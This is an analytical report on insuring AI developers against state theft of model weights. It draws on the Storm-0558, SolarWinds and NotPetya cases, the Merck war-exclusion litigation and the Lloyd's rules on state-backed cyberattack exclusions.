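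The other assumptions mostly make the record look more informative than it is. Developers that share a supplier could all lose their weights through the same flaw, so their records are not fully independent. Thefts from the last year or two may not be known yet. And if weights become more valuable, states will try harder to steal them, so the average rate over the past five years will understate next year's.

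Ten developers would need about 30 years without a theft (300 firm-years) to lower the bound to 1% if every theft came to light, and about a century (1,000 firm-years) if only 30% did. By contrast, Gallagher Re had more than 1,000 claims for ordinary cybercrime in a single sample.

A clean record is even less useful for comparing two developers. Suppose one has a 2% chance of a theft each year and the other has a 20% chance. If 30% of thefts are discovered, the safer developer has a 97% chance of five years without a discovered theft and the other has a 73% chance, so an insurer would most likely see two clean records.

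### A state chooses its target

A criminal who wants money can usually get it from many different firms, so a firm gains some protection from being harder to break into than others. But a state that wants a particular developer's weights can't get them from an unrelated firm with weaker security, so the developer's scan ranking matters much less.

Company size, the best predictor of ordinary claims, could also mislead an insurer about the risk from state attackers. A developer with modest revenue and a few hundred employees would look like a fairly small risk, even if its model weights were among the most valuable in the world.

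Storm-0558 was very selective. Its key, combined with a flaw in Microsoft's software, could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Microsoft believes the group limited its targets, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of detection. At the State Department, it went after staff who were preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing. An insurer that averaged those attacks over all Exchange Online customers would have calculated a tiny risk for each, which would have been far too low for anyone working on China policy.

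States can also change their methods when a defence works. After Microsoft invalidated the key, it almost immediately saw Storm-0558 trying to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that an attacker capable of the 2020 SolarWinds attack could have used many other means. Closing off one method might therefore prevent many ordinary claims but do little to lower the chance that a determined state gets in.

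Dambra, Bilge and Balzarotti point out in *SoK*, a survey of research on cyber insurance, that an assessment based on known vulnerabilities and attack tools goes out of date quickly because new ones appear daily. A state attacker may also be able to use vulnerabilities and tools that nobody else knows about.

### What could an underwriter have known beforehand?

Microsoft had its own threat intelligence centre and several specialist security teams, but the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Three of the weaknesses the board describes would have been hard to spot from an application form or a scan.

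The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had intended to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced keys for business accounts automatically, but staff replaced those for consumer accounts by hand, and they stopped in 2021 after the manual process was linked to a major outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. An underwriter who asked specifically about consumer keys could have learned this. But if the underwriter had asked only whether Microsoft had an automated process for replacing keys, the company could truthfully have answered yes.

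The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a flaw in how some applications checked tokens let it open business accounts too. This was a failure of internal segregation, the barriers that stop an intruder in one system from reaching another. Microsoft didn't know about the flaw, so even a form it filled in honestly would have left it out. Finding the flaw would have required testing whether a consumer token worked on a business account.

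Storm-0558 had also been inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. Microsoft believes that the group first compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer a login for its corporate network, and the group got in through the compromised device. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the theft of the key but has no direct evidence. If an underwriter had asked whether Microsoft checked the companies it bought for intruders, Microsoft could again have said yes, because it had tools for this and used them "where applicable".

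The SolarWinds attackers planted a backdoor (a hidden way in) in Orion, the company's software for managing computer networks. The backdoor was there from March 2020, according to Tenable's *Solorigate*, and became public in December. Bitsight explains that the attackers used SolarWinds' trusted update channel to reach its customers. Patching speed is one of the better predictors of ordinary claims that a scan can measure, but here, customers who installed the affected update promptly got the backdoor sooner. Prompt patching is still good practice, because it fixes far more vulnerabilities than it introduces. But an underwriter could have given one of these customers an excellent patching score while a state was inside its network.

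SolarWinds' own underwriter might have learned something useful by interviewing the right person. *SolarWinds Adviser Warned of Lax Security Years Before Hack* (Dissent, 2020) relays a Bloomberg report about a former security adviser who said that he had warned management about cybersecurity risks and that the company ignored his 23-page presentation proposing improvements. This is only his account, and his plan might not have stopped the attack. But no outside-in scan would find an internal presentation, and an executive applying for insurance has little reason to volunteer it.

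Multi-factor login and prompt patching do little to stop insiders, because they have permission to use the systems they steal from. Verizon notes that employees who steal proprietary data are often among the hardest to catch. An underwriter would have to find out how many employees can copy the weights, and whether anyone would notice if one did.

### Basic controls still count

Ordinary security measures can still help against state attackers. When Storm-0558 lost its key, it fell back on phishing, which staff training and multi-factor login can help to stop. It got into Microsoft's network in 2021 through a compromised laptop, which endpoint detection is meant to find. The State Department caught the group because it kept good logs and had people who read them. If the group was weighing its targets against the risk of detection, better monitoring may also have made some of them less attractive.

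The same controls also make an attack harder. A state that can get in with a stolen password doesn't need to use a secret software flaw or recruit an employee. If the password no longer works, it has to turn to more valuable methods like these. It may not bother for a low-priority target, but a top-priority OC5 operation has the budget to carry on.

An invented example shows why failing the checks is more informative than passing them. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer could resist a top-tier state attacker. Of the developers that could, 95% would pass an insurer's checks, as would 80% of those that couldn't. If the developer passes, the regulator's estimate should rise only to about 12%. If it fails, the estimate should fall to about 3%. The exact figures don't matter much. As long as most developers have decent basic security, a pass will do little to identify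 the few that could withstand a state.

### Could an insurer commission a harder test?

Besides using forms and scans, an underwriter can install monitoring software at the client and examine its security logs, according to Dambra and colleagues. An insurer could also make cover conditional on a test by hired attackers. Instead of repeating every step of a state's operation, they could start with an ordinary employee's laptop and login, then try to reach the weights and copy them without anyone noticing. This would measure internal segregation and detection directly, and would cover much of what happened to Microsoft in 2021.

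The Cyber Safety Review Board's work suggests that a thorough review can find differences in security between firms. The Board interviewed 20 organisations, compared Microsoft with other cloud providers, and found that the others had security controls Microsoft lacked. But it already knew what had gone wrong, and it had about seven months, Microsoft's full cooperation and help from US intelligence agencies. An underwriter would have to find the same gaps before an attack, with much less time and access.

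The industry's efforts to standardise its questions focus on more basic security. In an appendix to Verizon's study of claims, CyberAcuView's chief executive describes Control Assist, a free resource launched in November 2025. It matches insurers' common questions to 56 safeguards that make up "essential cyber hygiene". It is meant for small and medium-sized businesses, so it is weak evidence of how an insurer would examine a leading AI developer. It is also not evidence that insurers pay for tests modelled on a state's methods.

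Cost is an obvious obstacle to imitating a full OC4 operation. Such an operation can have a budget of up to $10 million, about six times the yearly premium of roughly $1.7 million on the $100 million policy in the first section. The laptop test would be far cheaper, but hired attackers can't legally blackmail an employee, and they don't have an intelligence agency's collection of secret software flaws. If they failed to reach the weights, that would be good evidence that the weights are secure against OC3 attackers, some evidence that they are secure against OC4, and not much evidence that they are secure against OC5.

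The result would also start to go out of date as soon as the developer changed its systems, so the insurer would need to repeat the test regularly. It has a financial reason to do that only if it would have to pay for a successful state attack.

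## Did the war exclusion apply to NotPetya?

Whether an insurer has to pay for a state's attack depends on the exclusions in the policy. Property policies routinely exclude war. The drug maker Merck spent more than five years in court with its insurers over whether that exclusion covered NotPetya, malware that the US and British governments blame on the Russian military. Merck won at trial level and again on appeal, where the judges read the exclusion as limited to military action. The two sides settled just before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

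### How NotPetya reached Merck

*Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the opinion of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, gives the fullest account of the facts. Merck and other companies in Ukraine used a program called M.E. Doc to send invoices and tax data to the Ukrainian government. Some time before 14 April 2017, attackers broke into the developer's systems and built backdoors into the program's updates. A Merck server in Ukraine checked for updates automatically, so it received the tampered versions.

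On 27 June 2017, NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and about 20,000 within five minutes. The total eventually passed 40,000. The malware encrypted files and displayed a ransom demand. Victims paid thousands of dollars within hours, but paying could not recover their files because NotPetya had no decryption key, according to *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, by the law firm Kennedys. Merck's factories and important software went offline, which disrupted its manufacturing, research and sales. NotPetya also spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil producer Rosneft.

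Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, as Liberatore (2023) reports in *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel*.

### What Merck had bought

Merck had 26 all-risk property policies for the year that began on 1 June 2017. They formed three layers that together covered up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. On a covered loss of $1.4 billion, Merck would therefore have paid $150 million and the insurers $1.25 billion.

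Merck's policies mentioned computers, although people often cite Merck as an example of silent cyber. The policies counted the "destruction, distortion or corruption of any computer data" as physical damage. A separate clause covered lost income if computers failed because of a malicious act "directed at" Merck. The insurers could have argued that nobody had directed NotPetya at Merck, since they later called the company collateral damage, but they apparently didn't. Pastor and Strutt submitted *Brief of Amici Curiae* to the state supreme court for manufacturers, drug companies and other business groups on Merck's side. They say the insurers accepted that the loss fell within the basic cover, so the dispute was about the exclusion.

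The exclusion applied to any loss that resulted from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or sovereign power, by military forces, or by an agent of either.

Merck reported its loss in July 2017. The insurers first sent a letter reserving their rights, which let them investigate without agreeing to pay. They did not expressly raise the war exclusion until March 2018, the month after the White House publicly blamed the Russian military. Merck sued on 2 August, and most of the insurers refused the claim on 20 August. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack.

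Many of the insurers settled with Merck over the next few years. Eight remained by the appeal hearing, with $699,475,000 of cover in dispute. That was just under 40% of Merck's total limits, so the eight might have owed less on a loss that didn't use up every layer.

### Two readings of "hostile"

The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not describe NotPetya, and relied instead on the word "hostile". They argued that it should be read in its broadest dictionary sense, which includes "adverse" and "unfriendly". On that reading, the exclusion applies whenever a government causes damage out of ill will or a desire to harm. A national trade association for insurers made much the same argument to the court.

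The wording gives this reading some support. If "hostile" meant only "warlike", the insurers would have had no reason to include both words, and "in time of peace" suggests that the clause extends beyond declared wars. But the reading is very broad. If customs officials let a foreign company's medicines spoil in port because their government disliked the company, that would be hostile in the insurers' sense, although few people would call it an act of war.

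Merck argued that NotPetya was a form of ransomware and not an official act of a state. It also argued that the exclusion required armed force, so it would not apply even if Russia had launched the malware to harm Ukraine. At the appeal hearing in February 2023, its lawyer added that even if some cyberattacks could amount to acts of war, putting malware into accounting software and interrupting a company's business was not one of them.

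The lawyer for the insurer AIG replied that Russia had launched NotPetya to cripple Ukraine's government and main businesses, and that "cyber is a battlefield". Judge Heidi Currier, the only judge to speak, asked how the action could be warlike when so much of the damage was in the United States. More than 80% of Merck's losses occurred there, according to Liberatore.

### How the courts decided

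Judge Thomas Walsh ruled for Merck on 6 December 2021. The court published his decision the following month, according to Dyson (2022), so some accounts date it to January 2022. It was a partial summary judgment, which means he decided one issue without a trial. A judge can do this when the relevant facts are not genuinely in dispute.

Walsh noted that no court had applied a war exclusion to anything close to these facts. He said insurers knew that states were carrying out cyberattacks, yet had left the wording virtually unchanged for many years. Merck could therefore expect the exclusion to apply only to "traditional forms of warfare".

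The Appellate Division, New Jersey's intermediate appeal court, upheld the ruling on 1 May 2023. Currier's opinion relies heavily on two rules of insurance law. Once a policyholder shows that a loss falls within the policy, the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies. Courts also read exclusions narrowly, partly because insurers write them and can make them clearer. Currier quotes an earlier court's remark that experienced all-risk insurers should have expected narrow readings and "calculated their premiums accordingly".

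Currier concluded that the exclusion requires military action. Applying it to NotPetya would stretch the word "hostile" to its "outer limit", since the attack was on an accounting software firm and its customers, none of whom were combatants. The court did not need to determine who was responsible, because on its reading the exclusion did not apply to an attack like this one even if a government had launched it.

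Currier's reasoning is doubtful where she equates the plain meaning of a word in an exclusion with its narrowest possible meaning. She also quotes a decision in which a state supreme court told judges to give exclusions a "fair interpretation", and the narrowest meaning of a word is not always the fairest. "Military action" is a reasonable reading of "hostile or warlike action", though probably not the only reasonable one.

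That might not have changed the result. If a clause has two reasonable meanings, New Jersey courts choose the one that favours the policyholder. The insurance industry wanted an exception for "sophisticated" customers such as Merck, which can afford expert advice. The judges found the wording clear, so they did not have to decide whether the rule applies to a multinational. Pastor and Strutt object to the exception because the same standard clause could then mean one thing for a homeowner and another for a large company.

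### The older war cases

None of the earlier cases involved a cyberattack. The Appellate Division used them to show that courts had applied similar exclusions only where there was a clear war or concerted military action.

In September 1970, two men acting for the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine hijacked a Pan American flight over London. The plane took on explosives in Beirut and flew to Cairo, where the hijackers' group destroyed it after the passengers had left, according to Casebriefsco's *Pan American World Airways, Inc. v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co*. Pan Am's all-risk insurers refused to pay, but Judge Hays (1974), in *Pan American World Airways, Inc. v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co*, held for a federal appeals court that they had to. He wrote that "war" in insurance law means hostilities between governments, or between bodies that are governments in practice.

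A New York federal court followed this approach in 1983, in *Holiday Inns Inc. v. Aetna Ins. Co.* Fighting between armed factions had damaged a Holiday Inn in Beirut, and the court refused to apply the war exclusion because the factions were not sovereign or quasi-sovereign states. The insurer was still negotiating the policy when the Pan Am decision came out and issued the policy five months later, so it had some warning of how a court might read the exclusion.

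Both cases help Merck less than they seem to. The insurers lost because the hijackers and the factions were not governments, which would not be a problem for Merck's insurers if Russia launched NotPetya. Hays added that the aircraft carried no military stores and that its owner did not belong to any of the warring countries, which is closer to Merck's position. But he also discussed the *Lusitania*, the passenger liner that a German submarine sank during the First World War. New York courts had held that a passenger's death was due to war although he was not a combatant, so Merck's civilian status alone can't settle the question.

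The Appellate Division had itself applied a war exclusion in *Diamond Shamrock* (1992). Diamond Shamrock had made Agent Orange, the herbicide US forces used in Vietnam, and wanted its insurers to pay its share of a settlement with veterans. The parties agreed that the product's only foreseeable use was to wage war, and the veterans' injuries had happened outside the United States, as the exclusion required. The insurers in the Merck case pointed out that the exclusion in *Diamond Shamrock* did not mention herbicides, just as theirs did not mention malware. Currier replied that the herbicide had injured soldiers in the war it was made for, whereas NotPetya had injured no soldiers and was not a military weapon in that sense.

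*Diamond Shamrock* also explains that war exclusions are meant to remove an insurer's liability "in circumstances in which it is impossible to evaluate the risks". Insurers calculate premiums from civilian experience, which is useless for predicting losses on a battlefield. The potential losses are also so great that many insurers don't want to cover war risks at any price.

Insurers put a war exclusion into nearly every policy, however good the customer's defences are, because they can't calculate that risk for any customer.

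The stated purpose partly supports the insurers in the Merck case. They could hardly have estimated the chance that a Russian operation against Ukraine would disable a drug company's computers in New Jersey. But a risk can be almost impossible to estimate without being a war risk. A criminal could write malware that spreads just as quickly and unpredictably, and nobody thinks a war exclusion would apply to that.

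### The insurers' best argument

The best precedent for the insurers is *International Dairy* (1970). During military operations in Vietnam, an unidentified aircraft dropped a flare that drifted onto a milk processing plant about five miles from Saigon and burned it down. The court held that the policy excluded the loss as the result of a "hostile act", even though a flare is not designed as a weapon and nobody had aimed it at the plant. The court added that putting out a navigation light could be a hostile act if done for a hostile purpose. A cyberattack seems similar, since it also does harm by disabling something that other people depend on.

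Menapace and Kennedy (2023) used this case in *Brief for Amici Curiae Experts in International Law* to urge the state supreme court to hear the insurers' appeal. They wrote for five specialists in security law, whom they describe as former US government officials.

- Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, when Russian forces occupied part of eastern Ukraine.
- The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, launched NotPetya to harm Ukraine during that conflict.
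- M.E. Doc was only the route. The company had little strategic value, but its software gave the attackers access to Ukraine's government, armed forces and economy.
- If a bomb or missile had wrecked the same computers, nobody would doubt that the act could be hostile, even if the computers belonged to a private company near the real target. Malware that makes computers useless should count in the same way.

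The Appellate Division called NotPetya "a non-military cyberattack against an accounting software provider", but the provider seems to have been the means of spreading the malware rather than its target. US prosecutors indicted six GRU officers in October 2020, alleging that they used the provider's software, M.E. Doc, to spread NotPetya to the companies that relied on it.

The brief also raises a good procedural objection. When a court decides an issue without a trial, it has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing that decision, here the insurers. They had Kroll's report and the White House's statement that NotPetya was part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine. The Appellate Division still described the attack as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective", which is partly a factual claim that the insurers disputed.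 Menapace and Kennedy wanted the supreme court to send the case back so that the parties could present their evidence, and did not ask it to find that Russia was responsible.

Another group of international lawyers supported Merck, telling the Appellate Division that "war" and "hostilities" have long meant the use of armed force between states, and that the US government has been careful not to broaden the terms to cover cyberattacks. One of them later wrote in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *International Law and Insurance Litigation* that insurance law, rather than international law, is the main framework for such disputes. New Jersey precedent supports that view. In a 1953 case about a soldier killed in Korea, a court gave "war" its ordinary and realistic meaning, not a technical legal one. A military manual is therefore weak evidence of what Merck and its insurers agreed to. But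 ordinary usage doesn't clearly favour Merck, since many people would probably call it hostile if an army wrecked computers across a country it was fighting.

The harder problem for the insurers is how far the damage was from the conflict. The milk plant was in a war zone, whereas most of Merck's losses were in the United States. But the exclusion has no geographical limit, and the version Kennedys reproduce applies regardless of what else contributed to the loss. If a court accepted that NotPetya was a hostile action, distance alone might not have saved Merck's claim.

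### Should the insurers have used clearer words?

Pastor and Strutt argue that the insurers could easily have avoided the dispute. A standard cyberattack exclusion called CL380 had been available since 2003. Some of Merck's other insurers had put cyber exclusions into their policies, but the eight that fought the appeal had not.

CL380 is less helpful to Merck's case than Pastor and Strutt suggest. It excludes harm from any malicious use of a computer, whether or not the attacker is a state. The eight insurers had agreed to cover corrupted data, and adding CL380 would have removed much of the cover they were selling. They needed a clause that excluded only attacks by states. They could have written one, but it would have been harder than adding a standard paragraph.

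Pastor and Strutt also point out that insurers have since written exclusions that explicitly mention states' cyber operations. They call this a "tacit admission" that the old wording did not cover such operations. That goes too far, because companies often rewrite a contract after a dispute to avoid repeating the argument, whatever they think the old version meant.

Industry statements from before the court rulings are better evidence. In 2018, an executive at the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler called the use of war exclusions against cyberattacks a "gray area". The broker Marsh wrote the same year that the exclusion should apply only to cyberattacks with results comparable to a military use of force. Marsh works for policyholders, so its view is not surprising, but the executive had no obvious reason to make his own exclusion sound weak.

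AIG's head of cyber insurance said in 2019 that she knew of no claim "that's been denied for NotPetya". That is hard to reconcile with the letters most of Merck's insurers had sent a year earlier refusing to pay, unless she meant only standalone cyber policies or AIG's own clients. National Union, the AIG company in the Merck dispute, had reserved its rights in August 2018 when the others refused to pay.

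Critics of the decision think the courts asked for too much detail. A lawyer for the insurers' trade association told the appeal judges that an insurer can't list every event that a broad exclusion covers. Kennedys point out that the exclusion doesn't mention bombs, aircraft or rockets either. They also complain that Walsh read the word "traditional" into the clause and ignored "hostile". *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023), by another law firm, DAC Beachcroft, calls his judgment "sparsely reasoned".

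The bombs are a fair comparison, and one could object that Walsh's ruling would exempt every cyberattack from the exclusion. The appeal ruling is narrower. Currier discussed "hostile" at length and required a connection to military action, not to traditional weapons. She also declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. An insurer could still argue that the exclusion applies to damage from malware that an army used to disable an enemy's air defences before a raid.

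### Mondelez, and the settlements

Mondelez, the maker of Oreo and Cadbury, had a similar dispute with Zurich American. NotPetya hit Mondelez twice and left 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops "permanently dysfunctional", according to court papers quoted in The Irish Times' *Mondelez sues Zurich over 100m cyberhack insurance claim*. Lawfare's *What Mondelez v. Zurich May Reveal About Cyber Insurance* reports that Mondelez estimated its losses at more than $100 million, including those from disrupted supply and distribution.

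Mondelez also claimed on an all-risk property policy. Its cover was arguably even more explicit than Merck's, since it included damage from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction". Zurich relied on an exclusion for a "hostile or warlike" act by a government. Simmons & Simmons' *Extent of cover for ‘silent cyber’ losses* shows that this exclusion closely resembled the one in Merck's policies. Mondelez sued in Illinois in October 2018.

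The parties settled in November 2022, so the Illinois courts never decided whether the exclusion applied. By then Walsh had ruled against the insurers in New Jersey, and Zurich American was one of the companies appealing his decision. It may have settled to avoid a second defeat, or just to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial.

The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed on 19 July 2023 to hear the Merck appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court to Hear Insurers’ Appeal Over War Exclusion* (2023). On 3 January 2024, just before the scheduled argument, three insurers told the court that the argument would not go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). The settlement terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack*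 (2024), so Merck may have received nearly all of the $699 million or much less.

The settlement left the Appellate Division's opinion in place. The opinion is a useful precedent for policyholders in New Jersey, but courts in other states don't have to follow it.

### What the courts did not decide

Neither New Jersey court decided who launched NotPetya. The parties disputed this, and the Kremlin has denied involvement. After the first ruling, Dyson observed that the decision gave no guidance on how insurers should attribute a cyberattack. With a different exclusion, the insurers might have had to prove Russia's role in court, where the evidence might have been less convincing than the governments' statements suggest.

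The courts also did not consider newer clauses that explicitly exclude states' cyber operations. Walsh criticized the insurers for failing to change their wording, which suggests he would have taken a clear clause more seriously. But courts must still read new exclusions narrowly, so an insurer that uses vague terms could lose again.

The judges also had no reason to ask how good Merck's defences were. An all-risk policy generally pays unless the policyholder committed fraud or caused the loss deliberately, so ordinary carelessness would not have defeated the claim. The rulings therefore provide no evidence about the quality of Merck's security. The speed of the infection suggests that its network had few internal barriers to slow the malware, but the malware arrived in an update from a trusted supplier, and other large multinationals were also infected.

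An outsider could not have learned much about those defences from the premium either. The insurers maintained that their policies excluded attacks like NotPetya. If they had believed that when they set the price, they would have charged Merck nothing for the risk of one.

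## What did Lloyd's require insurers to exclude from 2023?

In August 2022, Lloyd's of London told the insurers in its market to exclude some state-backed attacks from every standalone cyber policy that started or renewed on or after 31 March 2023. At a minimum, insurers must exclude war, and any state-backed attack that significantly impairs a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. Many summaries describe the rule as a ban on covering state-backed attacks, which is much broader than this minimum. Insurers may exclude more, and one of the standard clauses excludes every state-backed attack.

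### Whom the rule binds

Lloyd's is a marketplace rather than an insurance company. Investors, called members, back its policies through groups called syndicates, and firms called managing agents run the syndicates and employ the underwriters. Lloyd's oversees the market and keeps a central fund that can pay claims when a member can't, so it has good reason to worry about an event that hurts many syndicates at once.

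Lloyd's formally instructs syndicates through market bulletins, as the insurance broker Marsh explains in *Moving towards clarity* (2022). Bulletin Y5381, dated 16 August 2022, covered business that Lloyd's classifies under the codes CY (cyber liability) and CZ (property damage from cyberattacks). It did not bind insurers outside Lloyd's.

The bulletin also did not apply to ordinary property policies like Merck's. Lloyd's addressed those in a separate programme after 2019, which required insurers in every class of business to either cover cyber losses expressly or exclude them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026).

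### The five minimum requirements

Simmons & Simmons list four of the bulletin's requirements, and another law firm, Allens, adds the last in *The cyber insurance market reckons with the state malware threat* (2022). The exclusion must:

1. exclude losses from war, declared or not, unless the policy has a separate war exclusion;
2. exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities;
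3. make clear whether it also excludes losses on computers outside the impaired state;
4. set out a robust basis for the insurer and the customer to agree on which state was behind an attack;
5. define all its key terms clearly.

Only the first two requirements oblige an insurer to exclude losses. The insurer can choose whether to cover computers abroad, but the requirement about them obliges it to make that choice clear.

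If a state's hackers encrypted only a medium-sized retailer's systems, the country would function much as before, so the minimum exclusion wouldn't apply and the insurer would pay. If the same malware also shut down the country's banks and hospitals, the insurer would have to exclude the retailer's loss, or at least the part of it inside that country.

The bulletin's own wording probably caused much of the confusion. *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (Today's General Counsel, 2022) quotes a sentence in which Lloyd's asks for a clause excluding losses from "any state backed cyber-attack", unless it agrees otherwise. The detailed requirements are much narrower. *State backed cyber attacks*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, also gives the broad version first and the limits afterwards, so a reader who stops early gets the wrong idea. The trade magazine Insurance Times calls the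 usual description "somewhat of a misnomer", and Marsh stresses that Lloyd's did not ask for an absolute exclusion.

The threshold is still vague. Simmons & Simmons think stopping a country from functioning is a high bar, and ask how long an impairment has to last. For example, it is unclear whether the exclusion applies if a state's security services recover within a day. No court had answered these questions by March 2026.

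### How the model clauses work

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the managing agents, had already drafted four model clauses, dated 25 November 2021, eleven days before the first Merck ruling. The association revised them on 18 January 2023, before the new rule took effect. Insurers don't have to use them, but many of the alternatives are based on their structure.

Of the Lloyd's Market Association's four exclusions, the revised *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* leaves the policyholder with the most cover. That exclusion depends on four definitions.

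War means armed conflict involving physical force, whether declared or not, either by one state against another or as part of a civil war, rebellion or similar upheaval. Two states that only hack each other are not at war under this definition, however much damage they do.

Under the clause, a cyber operation is the use of a computer system by a state, at its direction or under its control, to interfere with other systems or the information in them. Interference means disrupting a system, blocking access to it or making it work less well, or copying, removing, manipulating, destroying or blocking access to information.

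An essential service is one that a state needs to maintain its vital functions. The clause gives financial institutions, health services and utilities as examples. The list is open, so an insurer could argue that telephone networks or food distribution also count.

An impacted state is one where a cyber operation has had a "major detrimental impact" on the state's security or defence, or on its functioning by disrupting an essential service. This phrase corresponds to "significantly impair" in the bulletin. The clause sets no minimum number of days, people or dollars.

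The clause then excludes the part of any loss that arises:

- directly or indirectly from a war;
- from a cyber operation that is part of a war or of the immediate preparation for one;
- from a cyber operation that causes a state to become an impacted state.

An exception preserves cover for computers physically outside the impacted state, whether the policyholder or one of its service providers uses them. But it applies only to the impacted-state exclusion, so if the operation is part of a war, those computers lose cover too.

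The impacted-state test depends on how the operation affected a country, not on the size of the policyholder's loss. A company could have every computer it owns destroyed by a state and would keep its cover if the country still functioned. A small firm with minor damage could lose its cover because the malware that hit it also crippled the power grid.

The Lloyd's Market Association's other clauses remove more cover. *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3* has the same exclusions without the exception for computers abroad. *War Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* also caps what the insurer will pay for any other cyber operation, with one cap for each operation and one for the whole policy period. The parties write in the amounts, and if they leave them blank, the policyholder has no cover for cyber operations at all. *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) excludes war and every cyber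 operation, whatever its scale.

### Three versions of the wording

Marsh had criticized the 2021 clauses on behalf of its clients. It then worked with Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, on a modified version of the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, and announced the result in August 2022. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* is undated, but the announcement means a version of it existed about five months before the association's own revision of No. 4. The table compares the Munich Re text with both versions of No. 4, starting from the 2021 version.

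| | No. 4, November 2021 | No. 4, January 2023 | Munich Re |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a cyber operation does | Disrupts, denies, degrades, manipulates or destroys information | Disrupts or degrades systems, or copies, removes, manipulates, destroys or denies access to information | Disrupts, denies, degrades, manipulates or destroys information |
| Whose computers | Those "of or in another state" | Any | Those of or in another sovereign state |
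| The state's role | Acts itself, or others act on its behalf | Acts itself, or directs or controls others | Acts itself, or directs or controls others |
| Wartime operations it excludes | Those in the course of a war | Those that are part of a war or of immediate preparation for one | Those that are part of a war |
| Retaliation between major powers | Excludes it if at least two of seven named states become impacted states | No separate exclusion | No separate exclusion |
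| Exception for computers outside the impacted state | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2023 revision was the only one of the three to include copying. All four 2021 clauses define a cyber operation the same way, so the other three omit copying just as No. 4 does.

If a state's hackers read and copy a company's files without changing anything, that is probably not a cyber operation under the 2021 and Munich Re definitions, so the exclusions for cyber operations would not apply. An insurer could reply that hackers usually have to manipulate something to get in, but the policyholder would have the better argument because courts read exclusions narrowly. The Storm-0558 group, for instance, forged login tokens as a means of reaching emails, and the definition is about what the state used a computer to do to information.

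The 2023 wording removes that argument. Under its No. 1 clause, the policy excludes all copying by a state, even if the only loss is an investigator's bill. Under No. 3 and No. 4, the insurer also has to show that the copying was connected to a war or had a major detrimental impact on some state. Copying files rarely interrupts an essential service, but it could harm a country's security or defence if the files were weapons designs. The difference between the clauses matters to an AI developer because stealing model weights means copying them.

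Other victims of the same espionage campaign could also lose cover. Storm-0558 took emails from the US State Department and many other organisations. If a court decided the operation had seriously harmed American security, a private American victim with the No. 4 clause would have no cover for its losses, because its computers would be in the impacted state.

The 2021 and Munich Re exclusions may leave a smaller gap when a government hacks a foreign company's office in the government's own country, because those computers are arguably not "of or in another state". The 2023 definition has no such limit.

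In other respects the revision favoured policyholders. The 2021 clauses counted the destruction of property "by or under the order of any government" as war, which, read literally, could include a hack that wrecked some computers. The 2023 definition of war requires armed conflict. The revision also dropped the exclusion for retaliation between China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the UK and the US. In the 2021 text of the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3*, that exclusion had no minimum level of harm, so an insurer could have argued that almost any Chinese or Russian operation against an American company was retaliation for an American one.

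### The seven clause types

Insurers and brokers then wrote many clauses of their own. Lloyd's worked with the association and the managing agents to sort the wordings by accumulation risk, according to Insurance Insider's *Lloyd's categorises cyber war wordings in aggregation clarity push*. Lloyd's introduced the resulting types in phases from 31 October 2023, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024).

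Bulletin Y5433, Lloyd's *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), then set out which types syndicates could keep using. In the table, "impaired" means "significantly impaired" as the 2022 bulletin uses the phrase.

| Type | What the clause excludes | Position under Y5433 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | All state-backed attacks, in war or peace | Allowed |
| 2 | State-backed attacks that are part of a war, and all losses from other state-backed attacks that impair a state | Allowed |
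| 3 | The same as type 2, except that losses outside the impaired state stay covered if the attack is not part of a war | Allowed |
| 4 | The same as type 3, except that losses from wartime attacks stay covered outside the warring states | From April 2024, only for renewals by syndicates that Lloyd's rates "Advanced"; banned from 1 January 2025 |
| 5 | Much the same as type 2 or 3, but with different tests for impairment: whether a state responds with force, and whether there is a broad impact on infrastructure | Allowed |
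| 6 | Varies, since these are non-compliant clauses that Lloyd's had temporarily permitted | Allowed until the existing permission expires, with no extensions |
| 7 | Varies, since these are other non-compliant clauses, or policies with no clause | Banned from 1 July 2024 |

These dates apply to insurance. For treaty reinsurance, in which a reinsurer covers a whole portfolio of policies, the restrictions on type 4 began in July 2024 and the ban on type 7 began in January 2025. Managing agents file declarations twice a year, which Lloyd's uses to monitor the types it allows.

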